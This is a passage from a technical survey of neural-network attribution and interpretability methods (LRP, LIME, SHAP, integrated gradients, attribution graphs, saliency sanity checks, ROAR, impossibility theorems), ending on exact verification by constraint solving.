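At (1, 1), the output of f is 2 − 1, so the first hidden unit receives 2 and the second receives −1. The first passes 1 to each input. The second has a weighted sum of 1 + 1 − 1, so it passes −1 to each input and +1 to its bias. Each input therefore receives a total of 0, and the bias receives the whole output. This matches Shrikumar and colleagues' finding that the original rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

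The total is still 1, but only if we count the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to avoid this: dividing the bias's relevance equally among the inputs, or leaving the bias out of the calculation. Either one gives each input of f a relevance of 0.5.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) ignores the network's weights and fits a simple surrogate model to its behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe the procedure in *Why Should I Trust You?*:

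1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies with random parts missing. Delete the missing words, or turn the missing patches grey.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give copies closer to the original more weight, for instance exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
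5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the network's outputs. The coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group, a problem the accuracy score had not revealed.

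The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If we fit a surrogate to f at the four corners of the input square, each input gets 0.44 with σ = 2 but only 0.02 with σ = 0.5. In the smaller neighbourhood, the fit gives almost no weight to (0, 0), the only corner where the output is lower. Sundararajan and colleagues made the general criticism that nothing guarantees that the neighbourhood extends beyond the flat part of the function.

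The chosen parts also cannot explain some behaviour. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, no set of patches can explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME's random sampling is another source of uncertainty, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions users not to overlook such sources.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and Shapley values all produce an explanation of the same form:

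g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is missing. Lundberg and Lee wanted g to match the model exactly at the original input. They also wanted an input's share never to fall when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same. If missing inputs must also get no share, only Shapley values meet both requirements. LIME can break the first requirement. Its surrogate for f predicts 1.25 at (1, 1) when the four corners have equal weights.

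Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP changes LIME's weights so that the fit produces Shapley values. A set of k inputs out of n gets the weight

(n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)]

With four inputs, each set of one or three inputs gets a weight of 0.25, and each set of two gets 0.125. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the model on both. For f, this means φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The surrogate then can't return 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and giving each input 0.5 minimizes the squared error.

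This saves time because a regression can estimate all the shares together from a sample of the sets. Lundberg and Lee found that this method needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders to reach similar accuracy. It can still be slow. Achtibat and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on an image model but left it out of their tests on larger language models because of the computation it required. Faster versions use a model's structure. Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and Tree SHAP works on decision trees.

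### What the axioms settle

It is hard to check attributions by experiment, because a strange result may come from the network, the method or the unnatural inputs used in the test. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore began with properties that any good method should have. Different papers use different names for them:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness, efficiency or local accuracy | The shares add up to the change in output from the baseline |
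| Dummy or nullity | An input that never affects the output gets 0 |
| Linearity | If one model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal shares |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same output for every input get the same shares |

Integrated gradients have all five properties, and so do Shapley values when missing inputs are set to a fixed baseline. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) presents Shapley values as the only method that satisfies its four axioms. That uniqueness does not rule out integrated gradients, because the Shapley theorem treats each input as either present or absent. Integrated gradients also use the network's behaviour between the baseline and the input, so the two methods can disagree at (1, 0.5).

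The axioms also allow disagreement about what a fair share is. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3 with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because a small change to the second would not change the output. Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues thought choosing between these answers was somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues thought it misleading to assign everything to one input, and added a rule called RevealCancel to bring DeepLIFT closer to Shapley values.

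DeepLIFT and LRP lack implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that agree everywhere:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives shares of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's different shares are a defect if they are meant to describe how the output depends on the inputs, but less clearly so if they are meant to describe the calculation, since the two networks calculate the same output differently.

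Even a method with all five properties discards information about how inputs work together. Compare f with two other networks at (1, 1), again with baseline (0, 0):

| Network | Loss from removing x1 | Loss from removing x2 | Shapley values and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, where either input is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which needs both | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
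| (x1 + x2)/2, the average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The shares are the same for all three networks, but removing one input distinguishes them. If either of two problems is enough to reject a loan applicant, fixing only one won't change the decision, even though each received half the blame. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. The next section covers limits that mathematicians have proved on what complete and linear attributions can reveal about a model.

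### Choosing a baseline

None of these properties selects a baseline, because each one describes how to divide the change in output after someone has chosen what to compare with. Completeness, for example, holds for any baseline. The following shares for f at (1, 1) all satisfy the axioms:

| Baseline | Output there | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
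| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With baseline (1, 0), the output doesn't change, so there is nothing to divide. Similarly, the bank's explanation would change if the bank compared the applicant with someone who narrowly qualified for a loan instead of with a typical customer.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image. But an input equal to its baseline always gets a share of 0, so a black baseline leaves black objects unmarked, as gradient times input does. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. If the baseline is also 0, blood sugar gets no share of the output, although that level would be fatal.

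The same article compares several alternatives for images. A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. The valid image farthest from the original has no matching pixels, but it contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise may match a few pixels by chance. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem, but it still requires choosing a distribution.

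SHAP involves a similar choice. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known inputs as the model's average output given those inputs, which depends on how the inputs vary together in the data. Suppose a model returns x1 and ignores x2, but the two are always equal in the data, with half the cases at 0 and half at 1. At (1, 1), knowing either input is enough to predict the output, so each gets 0.25. If we instead take the common shortcut of assuming that the inputs are independent, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) concludes that, despite the theorem that the Shapley value is unique, many different ones exist in practice.

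### Relevance in language models

A transformer's attention layers are awkward for relevance propagation. For each token, an attention layer scores the other tokens, converts the scores to positive weights with softmax, and uses the weights to add up information from those tokens. The ordinary LRP rule covers weighted sums with fixed weights, but here the network calculates the weights too. Achtibat and colleagues added rules for these steps:

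- When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each gets half the relevance of the product. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same answer.
- At a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, input i gets xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × the total relevance of the outputs).
- Normalisation layers, which rescale a list of numbers, pass relevance back unchanged.

The softmax rule loses some relevance by design. With scores of 2 and 0, the first output is about 0.88. If that output has relevance 1 and the second has 0, the scores receive 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and 0. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.76 to a hidden bias, because softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They report that earlier variants, which forced strict conservation at this step, could become numerically unstable.

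To test the method, they replaced tokens in order of relevance and recorded how the model's output changed. Replacing the most relevant tokens first should change the output quickly, and replacing the least relevant first should change it slowly. The following scores for LLaMa 2-7b measure the area between the two curves, so higher is better:

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
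| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP, an earlier version for transformers | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Achtibat and colleagues accept that such tests can create unnatural inputs and depend on what replaces each token, which is the baseline problem again.

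The method also gives a relevance for every internal unit. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", it identified a unit in the model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold. When the team switched this unit off and amplified another that responds to sweets, the model placed ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

### Attribution graphs

A share for each token can't show the intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, trace contributions through a language model's internal features:

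1. Train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's hidden layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Hold its attention weights fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder falls short, so that the combined model gives exactly the original output.
3. For each active feature s and each later feature or output t, calculate the contribution A = aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t.
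4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.

With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. If one earlier feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, another contributes 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 and the error term contributes 0.2, the feature's input is 1.2. This is completeness applied at each step instead of once for the whole network.

Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and "N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, which started at the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led to features for writing that word's first letter, and then to "DAG".

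In the researchers' tests on a small 18-layer model, the transcoder without error terms chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. But when the researchers altered the local model and the original in the same way, the two models' responses diverged over later layers, so a graph is better evidence for a short step of influence than for a long chain of steps.

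Fixing the attention weights also leaves gaps. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the token "B" in the prompt but doesn't show how the model picked that option. The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, a model may answer a question because other features have suppressed its "can't answer" feature. The formula gives that feature a contribution of 0 because the implicit baseline for every feature is "off", just as a black baseline gives black pixels a share of 0.

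### What the 2026 papers measure

After Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the software public, other teams extended attribution graphs to new kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) built them for Gemma-3-4b-it, which handles images as well as text, though human experts still had to work out the final circuits. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated some of this interpretation by having a language model group and label related features, but tested the method on only one model and 15 reference graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced contributions through image generators and found that they shifted from the text prompt to the image as generation proceeded.

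Researchers also kept looking for a better test of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how altering the inputs changes the output, and that training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. The shares for f fail the first requirement if the alteration removes one input, because each share is 0.5 but the output doesn't change. They pass if the only alteration is removing both inputs.

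For generated text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how well the model still reproduces an output sentence when it sees only the selected source sentences, and how well it does so without them. A good selection should score high on the first measure and low on the second. A low second score is hard to get because the model may reproduce a fact from memory after its source is removed. Selecting only x1 for f at (1, 1) would also fail on the second measure, since the output is 1 both with only x1 and without it.

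*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features with the effects of steering a model along those features. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not significantly predict its direction. In one of two settings, the weights of a simple linear model predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. An engineer could use the scores to decide which features to test first, but would have to run the test to learn which way each one pushes the model.

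## Tests of saliency and attribution methods

Researchers can't check a saliency map against a correct one, because they don't know exactly which pixels the network relied on. Instead, they have tested for consequences that should follow if a method works. For example, its maps should change when the network changes, and they should help people notice when the network relies on the wrong part of an image.

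### Randomising the network

If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying the learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and made a new map at each stage. They also tried randomising one layer at a time.
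- **Shuffled labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has only memorised its training images, and its answers on new images are no better than guesses.

The weight test used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The label test used the smaller networks. The team compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures.

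| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help debug a model.

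"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The outline of a bird in a saliency map therefore does not by itself show that the network recognised the bird's shape, because an edge detector would draw a similar outline from the image alone.

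Part of the resemblance comes from the architecture of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLU units are active. Uniform areas of the image all produce the same pattern of active units, and edges produce different ones, so edges show up in the gradient even if the weights are random.

Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. Suppose a row of four pixels is 0, 0, 1, 1. If the trained network's gradients are 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2. If a random network's gradients are −0.6, 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7, the products are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.7. Both maps mark only the last two pixels. The signs are reversed, but a map that shows only the size of each value would hide that.

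### Problems with the randomisation tests

A map may stay the same because the method ignores the network or because the same part of the image matters to both networks. An MNIST image contains a digit on an empty background, so a map for almost any network might highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image.

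In one task, each image showed a digit with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the added shape, and both reached 99% accuracy. In a second task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the published examples, and its maps differed clearly from those for an untrained network. The plain gradient did as well as guided backpropagation.

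These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it does so reliably on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed in the original test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method that ignores the model is useless for debugging, but they think the test is too weak to choose between methods that pass it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two further problems. The first is that a method that returned random noise would get an excellent score on the test. SSIM, a common measure of similarity, depends on how the values in two maps vary together, and two maps of random noise have almost no such relationship. Plain gradients often resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass.

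The second problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Suppose we take the network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and replace its output weights, 1 and −1, with random numbers a and b. At (0.3, 0.1) the second hidden unit is off, so the output is 0.4a, and gradient times input gives 0.3a and 0.1a. The first input gets three times the attribution of the second for any a other than 0. The pattern stays the same because it is correct for both networks. Similarly, if the lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, the output can't depend on that patch, whatever the upper layers are.

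Binder and colleagues also replaced parts of images with blurred copies and checked how well each method predicted the change in output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. Binder had helped develop LRP, but the mathematical objections don't depend on that.

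### Shifting every input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST images with brightness between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with the first layer's biases adjusted to cancel the change. The two networks had the same weights, gave the same outputs for corresponding images, and were both 98.3% accurate.

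We can shift the inputs of f in the same way. If u1 = x1 − 1 and u2 = x2 − 1, the shifted network is ReLU(u1 + u2 + 2) − ReLU(u1 + u2 + 1). The input (0.3, 0.1) becomes (−0.7, −0.9), and both networks return 0.4.

| Method | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.7, −0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.26, −0.34 |
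| Integrated gradients, baseline of the lowest values | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The results on MNIST followed the same pattern. Maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation did not change, while maps from gradient times input and the basic version of LRP did. Maps from integrated gradients stayed the same with a black baseline but changed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

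The team could also choose a shift that produced a misleading map. When they added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it, the boxes appeared in the integrated-gradients maps even with a black baseline.

For integrated gradients, the problem is mainly the choice of baseline. After the first shift, zero stands for white instead of black, so the method compares the image with a white baseline instead of a black one. If we shift the baseline together with the data, the map stays the same for any constant shift, including the boxes. But this requires knowing how the data was prepared, which an auditor who receives only a finished network may not know.

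### Deleting pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it rates highest and see how much worse the network does. But the network has never seen images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may fall because the images look strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining the network on the altered images. They call the procedure ROAR (remove and retrain):

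1. Use the method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Repeat this five times and average the results.

If an attribution method finds the important pixels, deleting them should sharply reduce the model's accuracy. Researchers tested 18 versions of these methods on ImageNet and on photographs of food and birds. For comparison, they also deleted pixels at random and pixels chosen by an edge detector.

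With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, retraining raised accuracy on ImageNet from 0.5% to 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images. The table gives the accuracy after deleting 90% of the pixels and retraining, so lower figures are better.

| Pixels deleted according to | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
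| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three standard methods did worse than chance, partly because the ranking kept the signs, so pixels with large negative values counted as the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, all three became slightly better than chance. Like SmoothGrad, the two successful methods start from noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad calculates how much they vary between copies. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. Applied to gradients on the food photographs, it left accuracy at 83.1%, a worse result than the plain gradient's.

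ROAR has its own weakness because it measures how much information about the label remains in the image. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, a network retrained without x1 can get the same answer from x2, so x1 will seem unimportant even if the original network used only x1.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) give a stronger example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Each image has two unrelated pixels, and its label is the value of the first. If a poor model relies on the second pixel, a map that correctly marks that pixel gets a bad score, because deleting it leaves the label intact. A rule that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect score, even though it does not depend on the model at all.

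They found that ROAR also gives better scores to maps with large connected areas. On a set of bird photographs, deleting 50% of the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, while deleting one random rectangle of the same total area left it 28% accurate. Neither choice uses any information about the network. Blurring the maps also improved their ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model. Blurring had a similar effect on scores from ROAD, a newer version of the test. The advantage of connected areas may explain some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

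### An impossibility theorem

These tests apply to particular methods and datasets. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit on a family of methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

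Suppose a bank scores applicants by income alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0 and the applicant's income is 0.8. The bank might use any of these models:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Income's share | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Score rises |
| 2 × ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No change |
| 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Score falls |

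Completeness fixes the share at 0.8 in every case, so an applicant who knows only the share can't tell whether earning more would help. The gradients, which are 1, 0 and −2, do distinguish the models. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because each of these functions could be one term in a larger sum.

The theorem makes two further assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the user is considering a class of models wide enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

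Now suppose the user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising one. For any rule that looks only at the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such rule can guarantee anything better.

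This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might not behave like the constructed examples. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

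People do use attributions to answer such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that a value near zero can't establish this without further knowledge of the model.

The theorem still leaves ways to answer these questions. Attributions correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for small enough input changes if the model is smooth enough. A user can also change the inputs and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. Under the paper's formula, five random trials would detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes roughly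 20,000 trials, so the method requires a lot of computation for whole images.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it orders every pair of inputs). The proof relies on Breiman's Rashomon effect. If two inputs are nearly identical, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. A ranking that orders the two inputs faithfully then has to change between the models, so it can't be stable.

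### Finding shortcuts

Some maps have nevertheless exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the horse classifier that relied on printed notes. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's tag, and LRP maps highlighted the tag instead of the horse. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type, not a deep network.

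The computer scientist Stephen Casper argues for judging interpretability tools by practical results of this kind. *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Casper's series of posts, calls for an engineering approach because the research has produced few tools that help with real problems, such as predicting how a model will handle new inputs or changing what it does. In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper discussed a benchmark in which researchers plant "Trojan horses", triggers that cause a chosen wrong output, in networks and check whether a tool can help find them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can compare the tool's results with a correct answer.

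The tag on the horse pictures was visible and easy to check once someone suspected it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one category. When they added the same signal to other images, networks that had learned the shortcut assigned at least 85% of those images to that category.

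When the tag was present, the maps highlighted it, even for normal networks that did not use it. The next table gives the similarity between the maps for tagged dog photographs and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
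| Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

An engineer could hardly use these scores to tell the two networks apart. One possible reason is that printed text has many sharp edges, which some methods highlight regardless of the network. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, another saw only the model's predictions, a third saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a fourth saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept chosen in advance. The table gives the median answers for models that relied on a shortcut, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

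| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible shortcuts clearly rejected the faulty models. A median of 3 is neutral, and people who saw SmoothGrad maps for normal models gave a median of 4, so the maps may have helped slightly.

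*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured how well explanations distinguish models that use a shortcut from models that don't. It found that the explanations often contain a good deal of information about the shortcut, but in a form people usually can't see. A program that compares many explanations might therefore find problems that a person looking at one would miss.

### Comparing maps with people's judgement

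In medicine, researchers can check whether a saliency map highlights the same area as an expert. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located disease less accurately than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities.

Saliency maps can be compared with areas marked by experts using the hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point lies inside the marked area. A low hit rate doesn't prove that a map misrepresents what the network uses. If a network detects disease from a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, a faithful map should highlight the tag and miss the lung. A doctor who wants to find the disease and an engineer who wants to check the network therefore need different tests.

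Some researchers have changed the network instead of the saliency map. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that works on separate patches of the image and is designed to be self-explaining. It performed nearly as well as a conventional network. Its average AUC was 0.907 versus 0.908 over ten conditions, and 0.902 versus 0.911 over all 14 conditions in the dataset.

Studies of whether maps help people predict a model's answers are less encouraging. Casper's review, *EIS IV a spotlight on feature attribution saliency*, found that some methods usually failed to help and others helped only occasionally. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in which attribution maps helped people with image tasks no more than the most similar training images did.

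These results are compatible with the study in which Grad-CAM heatmaps helped radiologists find lung cancer. The radiologists already knew what a tumour looks like, so a heatmap only had to direct their attention to the right place. By Casper's standard, the maps were useful for that task, even if they would be a poor guide to how the network would respond to a different scan.

### Tests on language models

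Researchers usually test attributions for text by removing words, and two measures are common. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the correct label falls when the highest-rated tokens are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied both measures in a controlled setting where neither particular words nor their positions indicated the label. If a method still favours the first word or the punctuation there, for instance, the preference can't reflect a real clue in the data.

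Generated text needs a different approach because a model's answer depends on its own earlier words as well as the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph of how each generated token depends on the prompt and earlier tokens, then uses it to trace the answer back to the prompt. Its graphs connect tokens; Anthropic's attribution graphs instead connect internal features. On two sets of questions, with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, adding the graph improved five existing attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%.

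The scores come from altering the prompt without retraining the model, so they have the problem that led Hooker's team to develop ROAR. Retraining a large language model for every comparison would cost far too much, and missing words may affect language models more or less than missing pixels affect image networks.

The definition of faithfulness can affect which method scores best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several non-equivalent definitions. One is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies automatically.

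Experimental details can also affect the results. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, attribution scores predicted the size of steering effects better when the researchers steered the model only at the last token, which the attributions described, than when they steered it at every token. In one of the two settings, the relationship was statistically significant only with last-token steering.

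## Exact verification by constraint solving

An exact verifier can sometimes prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a given set. Attributions and saliency maps can't prove this, though they can suggest what the network relies on. To search the whole set at once for a counterexample, the verifier writes the network, the allowed inputs and the negation of the property as constraints, then looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution contains a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds for every allowed input.

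### Writing the search as constraints

Suppose we want to prove that f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) never returns more than 1. Let h1 and h2 be the outputs of the hidden units and y the output of the network. A counterexample has to satisfy:

- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − h2
- y > 1

Only the ReLUs are difficult, since the other constraints are linear. The first unit's weighted sum is never negative, so we can treat the unit as always on and replace h1 with x1 + x2. The second unit can be on or off:

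- If it is off, x1 + x2 is at most 1 and h2 is 0. Then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 1 and contradicts y > 1.
- If it is on, h2 = x1 + x2 − 1. Then y = 1, which also contradicts y > 1.

Neither case has a solution, so f never exceeds 1. Settling the first unit in advance left two cases instead of four, and in a larger network each unit settled this way halves the number of cases.

### How Reluplex postpones the cases

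Katz and colleagues based Reluplex on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. Simplex allows some variables to start outside their limits, then repeatedly moves one of them back and adjusts others to keep the equations true. If a variable is outside its limits and no change to another variable can bring it closer to them, the constraints have no solution.

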